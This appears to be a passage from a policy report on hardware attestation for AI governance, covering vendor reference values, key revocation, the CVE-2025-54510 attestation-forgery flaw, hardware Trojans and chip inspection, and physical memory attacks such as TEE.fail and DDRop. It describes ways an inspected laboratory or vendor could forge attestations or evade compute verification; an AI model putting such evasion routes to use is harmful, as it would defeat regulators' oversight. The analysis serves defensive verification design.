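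### Supplying reference values

The regulator does not need the vendor to supply the expected measurement of the evaluation software. Asad and colleagues explain that whoever builds a virtual machine for an AMD processor can calculate its measurement beforehand, provided that each component compiles to exactly the same bytes every time. Even a timestamp left in a file would change the measurement. The builder can also sign the expected measurement, and AMD's secure processor will then not launch a virtual machine that doesn't match it. If the regulator held that signing key, its verifier could check for the regulator's signature instead of keeping a list of every approved version.

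The regulator is much less independent of the vendor at the layers underneath. NVIDIA runs a public service that provides reference values for its drivers and graphics firmware and, according to an IETF wiki page, for network cards and switches. NVIDIA signs these values and hosts them outside its customers' systems, which protects them from an intruder there, but outsiders may not know what the values represent. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had worked through the whole attestation process had to ask this on NVIDIA's forum. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit.

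If NVIDIA published a wrong reference value by mistake, honest machines would fail attestation and their operators would complain at once. But if it published the value for a flawed or malicious version, machines running that version would pass and their operators would have no reason to complain. A regulator that kept its own dated copies of the list could catch later changes, but not an entry that was bad from the start. With the vendor's other powers, too, people quickly report false alarms but can miss a false pass for years.

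### Deciding which versions are acceptable

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that a security claim depends on. When Intel has to repair part of it, the company releases corrected components, issues new certificates, and publishes a signed list that verifiers use to check which versions are up to date. Intel calls this process a TCB recovery. Its *Platform Security Guidance* lists five recoveries from February 2024 to February 2026, numbered 17 to 21.

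Intel publishes the list in two editions. The "early" edition changes when Intel discloses a flaw, and the "standard" edition follows 12 months later. A verifier that doesn't specify an edition gets the standard one, according to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's support forum. On Intel's published dates, a verifier using the default in October 2026 would use the August 2025 list. It would therefore rate a TDX machine as up to date until February 2027, even if the machine lacked the February 2026 fixes.

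For a time, verifiers relying only on Intel's root key could not tell its lists apart. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, explains that several lists had always been valid at once but had differed by at most six weeks. Intel extended the gap to as much as six months in March 2024 and to 12 months that November. An operator could then delay security updates for a year after disclosure without the customer knowing. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation services and so has an interest in the issue. He says that Fortanix raised the problem in September 2024 and that Intel began publishing signed numbers to distinguish the lists in April 2025. A verifier can now require a recent list, but only if someone configures it to.

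Some delay can be justified, because a cloud company can't restart all its servers on the day a flaw is disclosed and may have to wait for the server maker's version of the fix. However, a 12-month default seems far too lenient for a regulator that suspects the machine's owner. The owner could exploit the published flaw while the verifier still reported the machine as up to date.

Intel's software for checking attestations also had an ordinary bug that could leave items off the list of known security problems affecting a machine. Intel first identified the error with recovery 18, in late 2024, and released a fix in late 2025. The machine's overall rating was still correct, so many users would have been unaffected. But a regulator that accepted outdated machines unless they had one particular flaw might have accepted a machine with that flaw.

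After regular updates for a processor end, Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. Once that servicing ends too, Intel stops assessing the product for vulnerabilities, and a verifier using the newest list will get no positive result for it. This is reasonable security practice, but it means that Intel's commercial decisions can determine when a laboratory's working hardware stops counting as verifiable.

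### Revoking keys and running the services

A vendor revokes a key by telling verifiers to stop accepting the key's certificate. The three main vendors differ in how they distribute this and the other information verifiers need.

| What the verifier needs | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for chip keys | Online service; data centres can keep copies | Online service | The chip returns them with its evidence |
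| Revocation | Signed list | Signed list | Live reply from a status service |
| Acceptable versions | Signed list in two editions | Minimum numbers in security bulletins | Reference values from an online service |
| A verdict | Optional Intel service | The verifier reaches its own | Optional NVIDIA service |

A vendor that wrongly revoked a key could put an expensive machine out of use, which the operator would certainly notice. Trusted Computing Group notes that AI supercomputers have almost no slack, and that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. If the vendor failed to revoke a stolen key, perhaps because it didn't know about the theft or preferred not to announce it, the regulator would probably see nothing unusual. The regulator can blocklist a particular chip itself, without the vendor's help, but only once it learns of the problem.

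A verifier also needs a rule for when it can't reach the vendor. If it rejects every machine whose status it can't confirm, an outage at the vendor halts inspections everywhere. If it accepts them, an inspected laboratory that controls the network could hide a revocation by blocking the connection. Local copies of signed lists reduce dependence on live services, and Intel provides software for storing them in a data centre. The laboratory cannot alter a signed list, but if it runs the local store, it could withhold the latest one. The regulator's verifier should therefore sit outside the laboratory's network, or at least check how recent each list is.

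NVIDIA's customers depend most heavily on online services. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) compares a chip's evidence with reference values and returns a signed verdict. A compromised service could pass one favoured laboratory and treat everyone else correctly, and a regulator that saw only the verdicts could not detect this. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this arrangement as the highest level of security. That may be good advice for a customer worried about intruders in its own systems, but less so for a state that doesn't want to rely on NVIDIA.

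Running the verifier locally removes only part of the dependence on the vendor. Intel's verification service can check NVIDIA chips with a local component, but according to Intel's documentation, that component still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA announced that all three of its attestation services would require an access key, tied to an NVIDIA account, from 15 August 2025. It also collects the IP address behind each request and the chip's identity. NVIDIA could therefore learn which chips someone is inspecting and when, and it could cut off a customer's access. A regulator would notice immediately if it lost access, but it might have no quick remedy unless its contract with NVIDIA provided one.

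### Recovering from a flaw

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that the operator of a server with a recent AMD processor could forge attestation reports. This broke the assumption that AMD's protections withstand a hostile operator. AMD responded to the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) with new firmware. The dates below come from the researchers and from AMD's security bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026).

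1. The researchers told AMD on 3 August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw on 14 August. They agreed to keep it secret while AMD prepared a fix, and they told no cloud companies or customers themselves.
2. AMD released new firmware for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025. Operators had to get it from their server makers and install it.
3. Each updated chip had a new signing key, and AMD's key service had to supply a matching certificate. Asad and colleagues explain that a machine may run new firmware for a while but still sign with the old key, until the new certificates are available. The report gives both versions.
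4. AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026, with the minimum firmware version that verifiers should require for each product. That was 254 days after the first report and 120 days after the last of the main server fixes. One line of embedded processors still had no fix.
5. Verifiers then had to raise their minimum. One that nobody updated would have gone on accepting the vulnerable versions.

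Raising the minimum works because an AMD chip's key depends on its firmware version. A machine with the old firmware should be unable to produce the new version's signature, even if its operator can falsify other parts of the report. But the verifier must use the right minimum for each product, which is 5 for the EPYC 9005 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 29 for the 7003 series. A verifier that required 28 for all of them would reject an updated 9005 and accept a vulnerable 7003.

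The bulletin was less helpful about the flaw's severity. AMD scored it 5.9 out of 10 and described a possible compromise of "guest system integrity", without mentioning forged attestations. AMD said the flaw affected some products in its newest generation, Zen 5, but also listed fixes for two older generations. The researchers had tested only Zen 5, so a regulator with attestations from older machines would have had to ask AMD whether those machines had ever been vulnerable.

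Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, even though the cloud company may be the attacker. In AI governance, the inspected party would likewise receive the fix before the inspecting party knew about the flaw. From late November 2025, a capable operator could have compared the new firmware with the old to look for what AMD had changed. The regulator would have had no public reason to reject the old version until April. AMD could shorten this gap by telling regulators in confidence, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

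Attestations signed before the fix still verify, but they are weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory cheated on an evaluation. Let q be the chance that a cheating laboratory could forge a valid attestation, and assume that an honest laboratory always gets a valid one. After receiving a valid attestation, the regulator should put the chance of cheating at

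0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

The answer is about 0.1 per cent if q is 1 per cent, and about 2.2 per cent if q is 20 per cent. If q is 100 per cent, the answer is 10 per cent, and the regulator has learned nothing from the attestation.

The right value of q depends on the date. Before August 2025, the laboratory would have had to discover the flaw itself or learn of it from someone who had. The flaw became easier to discover once the fix was circulating. After the researchers published their paper and code, the regulator should have assumed that any capable operator with a vulnerable machine could forge reports. The regulator needs its own record of when each attestation arrived, since an operator could otherwise forge one later and claim it was old.

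A regulator that doubts an old safety evaluation can have the laboratory repeat it on an updated machine, as long as the laboratory has kept the model and the regulator has its hash. Some claims are much harder to recheck, such as a chip's signed count of its computation, because the laboratory can't easily repeat a training run that took months.

A higher minimum version is also useless if somebody has extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its keys. Asad and colleagues report that researchers did this on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge reports for any firmware version, and that AMD has patched the initial weakness. The patch doesn't protect a chip whose secret somebody has already copied. The regulator would have to stop accepting that chip's attestations, which it could do only if it knew which chip was compromised.

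The vendor also decides which flaws to fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the company's secure processor. AMD considers the flaw outside its threat model because the attack requires physical access, but it supplied a fix as an extra precaution. That classification may satisfy AMD's cloud customers, but a regulator would need to guard against physical attacks when the company it is checking owns the data center, and it cannot make AMD fix the next such flaw.

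### Moving approval to the inspecting party

Baker and colleagues consider verification between states when the chip's designer is untrusted. They say that the inspecting party would have to prevent the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware, and that this appears to require revoking the designer's key. They find it somewhat reassuring that revocation is a common feature of cryptographic systems.

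Before the vendor's authority over firmware could be removed, the chip would need to accept a key belonging to the inspecting party. That party would examine a version of the firmware and sign it, and the chip would then permanently stop accepting the vendor's signature, perhaps by burning a fuse. Unless an existing chip already allowed this, the vendor would have to sign the update that removed its own authority. The inspecting party could then try to install new vendor-signed firmware on some of the chips and confirm that they rejected it. This would be good evidence that the known key no longer worked, but it couldn't rule out a second key that the vendor hadn't disclosed.

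Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn a chip's first firmware into it permanently, so a flaw there may be impossible to patch. Revoking the firmware key doesn't erase any vendor copies of device secrets or remove the vendor's authority to certify keys. Reference values from the vendor would also be suspect. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create their own by jointly simulating a compliant start-up on protected hardware. This would establish what hash the agreed firmware produces, but somebody would still have to examine the firmware for hidden functions.

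Repairs would be the biggest difficulty. AMD took 115 days to release its first fix for CVE-2025-54510, even though its engineers knew the design. After a revocation, the inspecting party would have to wait for the vendor's fix and then study it before signing, and every chip would remain vulnerable in the meantime. If it signed without studying the fix, it would still have the power to block updates but would not know what it was approving. If it lost its signing key, nobody could repair the chips.

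The inspected party also has reason to object, because whoever holds the new key could sign firmware that copies its models or shuts down its data centre. Requiring signatures from both sides would reduce that danger, but either side could then block an urgent repair.

A domestic regulator can get some of the benefit without changing the chip's keys. It can have its verifier accept only firmware versions it has approved. The laboratory may then install a newer version but can't use it for attestation until the regulator approves it. This works best when the evidence contains a hash of the firmware. If the evidence contains only a version number, the regulator still relies on the vendor not to sign two programs under the same number. Revocation seems worthwhile mainly between states, when one side believes the vendor would sign malicious firmware for the other.

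### When the vendor is also the operator

Trusted Computing Group says that customers may take some assurance from a vendor that is separate from the cloud operator, since this makes collusion less likely, but that the situation has become more complicated as cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Google designs its own AI accelerators, installs them in its own data centres and uses them to train its own models. Amazon was both vendor and operator in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing accelerators with Broadcom.

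A dishonest laboratory that buys its chips needs somebody at the vendor to sign F′ or endorse a false key. If the laboratory and the vendor are one company, its managers can arrange this internally. They could supply a reference value that matches special firmware, load the firmware for the day of the evaluation, and remove it afterwards. The attestation would be valid, but the regulator would still have to trust the operator.

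In such a company, attestation can still expose an intruder or a rogue employee who has no access to the signing keys, and it can assure managers that their own machines are in order. Apple's signing ceremonies and outside audit show how far internal separation can go, but a company under inspection can reorganise its teams and choose its auditors.

The argument for using a separate vendor is largely that it has a reputation to protect. A chip company sells to many customers who rely on the same keys and firmware process. If it forged evidence for one laboratory and the other customers found out, it could lose far more than that laboratory's business was worth. The laboratory would also take a risk by asking, since an engineer at the vendor could report the request. A vendor that cares only about money will refuse a payment smaller than its expected loss, which is the chance of discovery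 multiplied by the cost of discovery.

Discovery of fraud would do enormous harm to a large vendor, but it may be unlikely. As the firmware example shows, a false attestation can look the same as a true one. Even if somebody found the malicious firmware, the vendor could plausibly call it a bug, because genuine bugs are common. In February, AMD (2026) announced fixes for flaws that its own and outside auditors had found, and a May bulletin from AMD (2026) covered more flaws in its secure processor and SEV-SNP. Customers have generally stayed with chip vendors through such announcements, so concern for reputation probably deters provable fraud more than it deters carelessness or a well-disguised backdoor.

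The separation between chip vendors and AI developers is a matter of degree. NVIDIA, for example, has invested in its customer OpenAI. A company that both makes chips and develops AI may have a reputation to protect, particularly if it rents its chips to outsiders who depend on its attestations.

Even so, a separate vendor is an advantage for a domestic regulator. If a company makes and operates its own chips, the regulator should treat a valid attestation as the company's own statement, well protected against tampering by outsiders and junior staff. For the attestation to be stronger evidence, somebody outside the company would need to control at least one thing the company could otherwise falsify, such as the approval of new firmware. A separate vendor would matter less to a rival state, since a government could compel both the vendor and the operator.

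## Checking that a chip matches its published design

Even a regulator that approves every firmware version itself still relies on the circuits that run the firmware. A chip with a hardware Trojan might leak its device key, or report an approved hash for software that nobody has approved. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that nobody can patch or remove a Trojan once the chip has been made. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, Shavit warns that a supply-chain attack could let a state fake its chips' activity logs without detection, but he leaves full protection against this outside the paper's scope.

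### From a design to a chip

Engineers first use a hardware description language, which resembles program code, to describe what a chip should do. Software turns this description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Software then turns the netlist into a layout, a drawing of every shape the factory must produce. The factory uses the layout to make masks, which work somewhat like stencils for printing circuits onto silicon. Much of the logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that typically come from the factory's library.

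To rule out a Trojan, an inspector would have to establish three things:

1. The chip matches its layout. Somebody at the factory could have changed the circuits, or somebody could have altered the layout file on its way there.
2. The layout matches the design. The designer could publish a clean description and send the factory a layout with an extra circuit in it.
3. The design has no hidden functions. A chip can match its design perfectly and still have a backdoor, because the design has one.

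An inspector can use microscopes to compare a chip with its layout. To compare the layout with the design, the inspector can recover the netlist from the shapes in the layout, as specialists already do when they study failed chips or gather evidence for patent disputes. The inspector could also rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues point out that this software may give a different result each time, and that running it on a modern design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They list matching a scanned layout to its description as an open research problem. The matching should be easier if the designer provides the netlist, since chip companies routinely check layouts against netlists before manufacture.

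### When the designer is untrusted

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions behind today's trusted execution environments, including that the design is secure and that the manufacturer has followed it. If the regulator distrusts only the factory, an honest designer can supply the true layout and explain what each circuit is for, so the inspector mainly has to look for differences between the chip and the layout. If the regulator distrusts the designer, a match provides little assurance, and someone has to understand the design well enough to confirm that nothing in it serves a malicious purpose.

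Finding a deliberate weakness in the design itself is much harder, even when the design is public. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think such weaknesses might be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences, because that field is less well established than cryptography. They propose that the designers justify each choice to reviewers from rival states. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit has stated properties, could also help. Baker and colleagues describe it as labour-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware, so it seems more suitable for a small security circuit than for a whole graphics processor.

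A designer can also deceive a regulator without hiding any circuit, by understating how fast the chip is. If a rule limits the computation in a training run and the regulator estimates it from the number of chips, chips twice as fast as specified would let the laboratory do twice as much computation as the regulator estimates. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones for a rough check, or scanning the new chips for a precise one.

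Most research on hardware Trojans does not address this situation. Baker and colleagues say that the field often assumes an untrusted manufacturer or assembly company, and Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is benign. Who should inspect a chip also depends on who is suspect. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) considers inspection by the device's manufacturer, which can work if the manufacturer is honest and its suppliers are suspect, but not if the manufacturer is malicious. The device's users may have no engineers who can inspect it. According to the paper, a government or public body would be the most reliable inspector but could not inspect every device.

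### Why a chip cannot vouch for its own circuits

Attestation covers the firmware and programs that a chip hashes, but a chip cannot hash its own transistors. The hashes also come from the circuits in doubt, so a hardware Trojan could falsify them just as malicious firmware could.

Baker and colleagues raise a similar problem with a chip's first firmware, which in effect attests to itself and could hide its own malicious features. They suggest physically scanning the memory that stores it, ideally only the part that holds the first program to run. Attestation should still detect cruder tampering with firmware.

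Testing the chip from outside doesn't rule out a Trojan either. Factories test every chip for manufacturing faults, but a Trojan can stay dormant until it receives a rare trigger. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical testing because it is cheap and harmless to the chip, but only to complement physical inspection, not to replace it.

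### What an inspection involves

A chip's label is poor evidence of what is inside. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Huang recalls investigating a faulty batch of memory cards. All the cards he surveyed carried the same brand and capacity, but when he dissolved their casings, destroying the cards, he found a great variety of chips.

Inspecting a processor for Trojans goes roughly like this:

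1. Technicians remove the package. They then either thin the chip from the back until the transistors are visible, or strip off its layers one at a time from the front, which is called delayering.
2. A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of overlapping images, and software stitches them together.
3. The software aligns the result with the layout and checks whether each cell looks as it should.
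4. A person examines the places that the software has flagged.
5. To recover the whole circuit, the team images the wiring layers as well and traces the connections between cells.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies of the chip to different depths and imaging them at the same time, or by using microscopes with many electron beams. Both options cost more, and the first destroys more chips.

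Methods that leave the chip intact cannot yet replace destructive inspection. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, while infrared imaging cannot resolve enough detail. Huang developed the infrared method for people who trust no third party, least of all the vendor, and want to inspect their own chips. He observes that vendors of secure chips usually prioritize tamper resistance over ease of inspection. A regulator would want both, but the features that stop a laboratory from opening a chip may also make an honest inspection harder.

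### Forty changes in four chips

In the best-known public test of such an inspection, a German-led team compared images of four chips with their design files. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides the images and layouts, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the experiment. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with finer features. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had their design files. Since nobody could insert a Trojan into a finished chip, Moos altered the files instead, and his colleagues searched for differences without knowing what or where they were.

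He replaced ten cells in each layout with others of the same size. Six were functional cells, which perform logic, and four were filler cells, which fill gaps. The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 30 in the three older generations. Its software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. Puschner said the results were cause for "cautious optimism".

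All three misses were functional cells in the 28-nanometre chip, the newest generation, where the team missed half of the changes that could have altered the chip's logic. Dirt was part of the problem, because at that scale a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The team expected a clean room and a more specialised microscope to help.

Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a different method, which compares the positions of vertical connections in each cell. The table shows both sets of results for the functional cells.

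| Generation | Functional cells changed | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new method found every change, including the three that the original team had missed, without needing better images. At 65 nanometres, however, it raised many false alarms by mistaking bright blemishes for connections. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together because they tend to fail for different reasons.

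The 24 changes were not a demanding test. Dorschel and colleagues also found that all four libraries contained cells with different functions that looked almost the same in the images, so an attacker who exploited this similarity would probably evade this kind of inspection. No vendor has had to respond to the finding, because the libraries are anonymized in the published data.

The designer can remedy this by avoiding the ambiguous cells, so that any substitution shows up. In a trial design at 28 nanometres, this increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. But the designer has to do it before manufacture, so it protects against a dishonest factory but not a dishonest designer. It also does not cover every change a factory could make. Dorschel and colleagues considered only the substitution of one library cell for another, and they write that no practical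 defence exists against a factory with essentially unlimited freedom to alter the chip.

### From test chips to AI accelerators

Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations* reports an inspected area of about two square millimetres for one of the test chips. NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors. If it had a billion cells, which is only an order-of-magnitude guess, the 2023 rate of false alarms would produce about 330,000 of them per chip. Checking each one for a minute would take a person 5,500 hours. Better software could reduce this considerably, but software that ignored alarms much more readily would also miss more real changes.

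The H100's features are also much finer. Mass production at 28 nanometres began around 2011, and the H100 is made with TSMC's 4N process, which is several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues found a marked increase in similar-looking cells between 40 and 28 nanometres and predict that the trend will continue, though their prediction is based on four libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. They are also optimistic that their detection method will work on newer processes, as long as the connections in each cell remain visible and distinctive. The reanalysis uses the 2023 images, so neither study is evidence of how well inspection works on a current AI chip.

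*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) attributes the limited use of thorough chip inspection to the need for special facilities, costly equipment, skilled analysts and long inspection times for each device. Laboratories therefore usually reserve it for small samples, high-risk batches and parts that already look suspicious. According to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), machine learning could speed up the comparison between a chip and its design, but delayering and imaging even one chip takes so much effort that a single organisation would struggle to collect enough training examples.

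Analysing the images is the easy part of the check. For the 28-nanometre chip, Dorschel and colleagues estimate that it takes about 24 hours of processing on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because an inspector cannot compare a chip with a layout that the vendor won't disclose. The vendor may also not be free to disclose the factory's cell library. Even the files that Puschner and colleagues released, for chips from academic research, show only the outlines of the cells with anonymous labels. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI chip vendors might lose less from disclosure than they expect, since others have reportedly stolen much of the leading designs already, and customers might value the extra assurance. An inspector could also examine a design inside a protected computer that keeps it confidential, but both sides would need an independent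 reason to trust that computer, so this can't be the first step.

### How many chips to inspect

Delayering destroys the chip, so no laboratory can use a chip that has been inspected this way. The inspector therefore examines a sample and infers from it whether the other chips match the published design.

Suppose a share f of a large stock of chips is altered, and the inspector picks n at random. Each pick has a chance 1 − f of being an unaltered chip, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

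1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1 per cent, 299 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. The formula assumes that each chip is returned to the stock before the next is picked. This makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the stock, but it overstates the number of inspections needed when the sample is a large part. If k of the N chips in stock are altered, a better approximation of the chance is 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ. The table applies this to a stock of 100,000 chips.

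| Altered chips among 100,000 | Inspections for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 300 chips in the second row would cost $9 million, which a government might accept for a major agreement. The 25,900 chips in the fourth row would cost about $777 million, and the laboratory would lose a quarter of its hardware.

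These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the chance of recognising one is d, the first formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. If d is 50 per cent, the number of inspections needed rises from 299 to 598. The new formula still assumes that misses are independent, but a Trojan that looks exactly like the approved circuit would escape every inspection, however large the sample.

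Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. They calculate that this would give a 63 per cent chance of catching an attacker who slips in 1,000 altered devices. The chance falls to about 1 per cent if the attacker slips in only ten. They suggest that inspectors might do the most expensive imaging on only some of the sampled devices.

Inspecting a sample of chips is useful mainly when a whole production run has been altered. A factory prints many chips from one set of masks, so a Trojan in the masks ends up in all of them, and thoroughly inspecting a few should be enough to find it if it is visible. To alter only ten chips, an attacker would probably need a second set of masks and a separate run, and would then have to get those chips to the right customer. This would be expensive, but not obviously beyond a state's means. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning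 devices to customers at random, which would make it harder to target a customer. The inspectors should also choose the sample themselves, since a laboratory that knew which chips were altered would hand over only unaltered ones.

The number of altered chips an attacker needs depends on the rule being enforced. Aarne and Petrie expect that evading limits on AI development would take a large number, but that smuggling a powerful model out of a protected system might take only one. In the safety-evaluation case, the laboratory needs altered chips only in the machine that runs the test. The regulator could pick that machine at random, which would not require destroying anything. If ten of 100,000 chips were altered, a randomly chosen server with eight chips would have at most a 0.08 per cent chance of containing an altered one. Random selection works only if the laboratory cannot substitute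 a different machine.

### Inspecting only the security block

An inspector could save much effort by examining only the part of the chip that holds the keys and checks the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the scan to a known security module. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for small circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that would each meter a chip's permitted computation. One circuit would contain at most a two-millionth of an H100's transistors. But the chip would have 10,000 copies, and an attacker would need to alter only some of them, so a thorough inspector would have to examine up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the chip.

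A guarantee processor is an additional processor that would monitor the data going in and out of an AI accelerator and check that the accelerator's use follows agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Because the guarantee processor can be separate from the accelerator, a designer might be able to make it with an older manufacturing process, whose features are easier to image, provided that it was still fast enough.

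Baker and colleagues object to relying on a published security block because it may be a decoy. The block could match its design exactly while the chip starts up or signs attestations using a different circuit. So the inspector also has to check how the block connects to the rest of the chip. The block must receive the actual firmware and be able to stop the main processor from running anything else, and no other circuit should be able to use the device key.

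The last of these requirements is the hardest to check, because showing that no other circuit can access the key means tracing every path from where the chip stores it. In a large accelerator, those paths may extend well beyond the block. A separate guarantee processor has fewer connections to trace, and some are visible on the circuit board. However, the accelerator might still be able to communicate without going through the processor, so inspecting the processor alone would not be enough either.

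### Overseeing the factory

Inspectors could also watch the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie describe how an international body might do this for guarantee processors:

- The body locks the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, and a machine needs authorisation from the body's representative to produce anything else.
- Cameras and on-site staff from each major bloc monitor every facility, which also controls access and checks employees' backgrounds.
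- Somebody other than the manufacturer tests each processor, and random assignment decides which testing facility receives it.
- The chips travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging.

Unlike sampling, these measures apply to every chip, so they offer some protection against an attacker who wants to alter only ten chips. But an inspector on the factory floor would not recognise a mask with a few altered cells, and would need to know that the mask was made from the approved layout file. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticating layout files when the designer submits them, protecting them from changes, and logging who alters them. An inspector could compare a hash of the file at the mask maker with a hash of the approved layout, but the equipment that computes the hash would then need protection too.

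Oversight on this scale would be easiest in a factory that makes only guarantee processors. TSMC makes chips for many competing companies, which might well object to foreign inspectors and cameras near their designs. A factory in a state that the inspecting party distrusts could also refuse access altogether, but that party would then at least know it had no assurance.

Oversight also comes too late for chips that already exist. The inspecting party can only sample them, and if it finds an altered chip, it may not be able to tell whether the factory altered it or someone swapped the chip after delivery.

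## Attestation when the inspected party holds the hardware

A chip that leaves the factory as designed can still produce false attestations later, because the inspected laboratory then holds it for years. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise protection against an attacker who physically possesses the machine. Since September 2025, several research teams have shown how little such an attacker would need.

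### What the vendors leave out

Intel states that the memory encryption in its server processors gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access and no protection if that attacker alters data or replays old data. It therefore treats such attacks as out of scope, and does not plan to assign a CVE number, the industry's identifier for security flaws, to those that researchers reported in autumn 2025. Intel had already described this limit of its encryption in 2021, in the paper by Johnson and colleagues. Without a CVE number, a regulator's verifier that relies on the vendor's list of known flaws may continue to rate an affected machine as up to date.

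AMD takes much the same position. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it places this kind of attack outside its published SEV-SNP threat model and says no fix will follow. The January 2020 technical paper containing that threat model also warns readers to treat its descriptions as goals, not guarantees.

NVIDIA's white paper on the H100's security features has a section on threats that are out of scope. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a RAND report as saying that these features, which NVIDIA designed for clouds with many tenants, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

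For most customers the exclusions are reasonable, because a cloud company guards its data centres and has its own reasons for wanting the protection to work. Stronger protection also uses memory and reduces speed. Intel's first SGX processors could detect when someone had replaced new data with old, but only within a protected region of about 128 megabytes, and Intel dropped the check when it extended SGX to servers with hundreds of gigabytes. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that Intel's reply to one of the findings came with advice to keep servers in secure premises and use cloud providers with independent physical security.

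Intel's advice might be a little awkward even for cloud customers, because the provider's staff, whom the protection is supposed to keep out, have physical access to the machine. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers found one of the attacks, mentions data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware. A customer can judge that risk and accept it, but a regulator that followed Intel's advice would be relying on the locks and guards of the laboratory it is inspecting.

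### The findings of 2025 and 2026

Three findings came out within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2025.

- Battering RAM defeated Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, using a device that cost about $50 according to Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, and both vendors replied that physical attacks were out of scope.
- WireTap exposed attestation keys from Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, using equipment that cost roughly $1,000 at most, and Intel gave the same reply.
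- TEE.fail did similar damage to Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on newer servers for under $1,000, after which Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's out-of-scope statement unchanged and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out a fix.

TEE.fail also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's scheme uses a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor as its trust anchor. An AI server needs endorsements from both NVIDIA and the processor vendor, and the failure of the processor vendor's chain was enough to break NVIDIA's attestation.

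The main case is DDRop, an attack from September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google used brief physical access and a device costing under $200 to take full control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX and forge their attestations. It reports more limited effects on AMD SEV-SNP, and says both vendors responded that the attack was outside their threat models.

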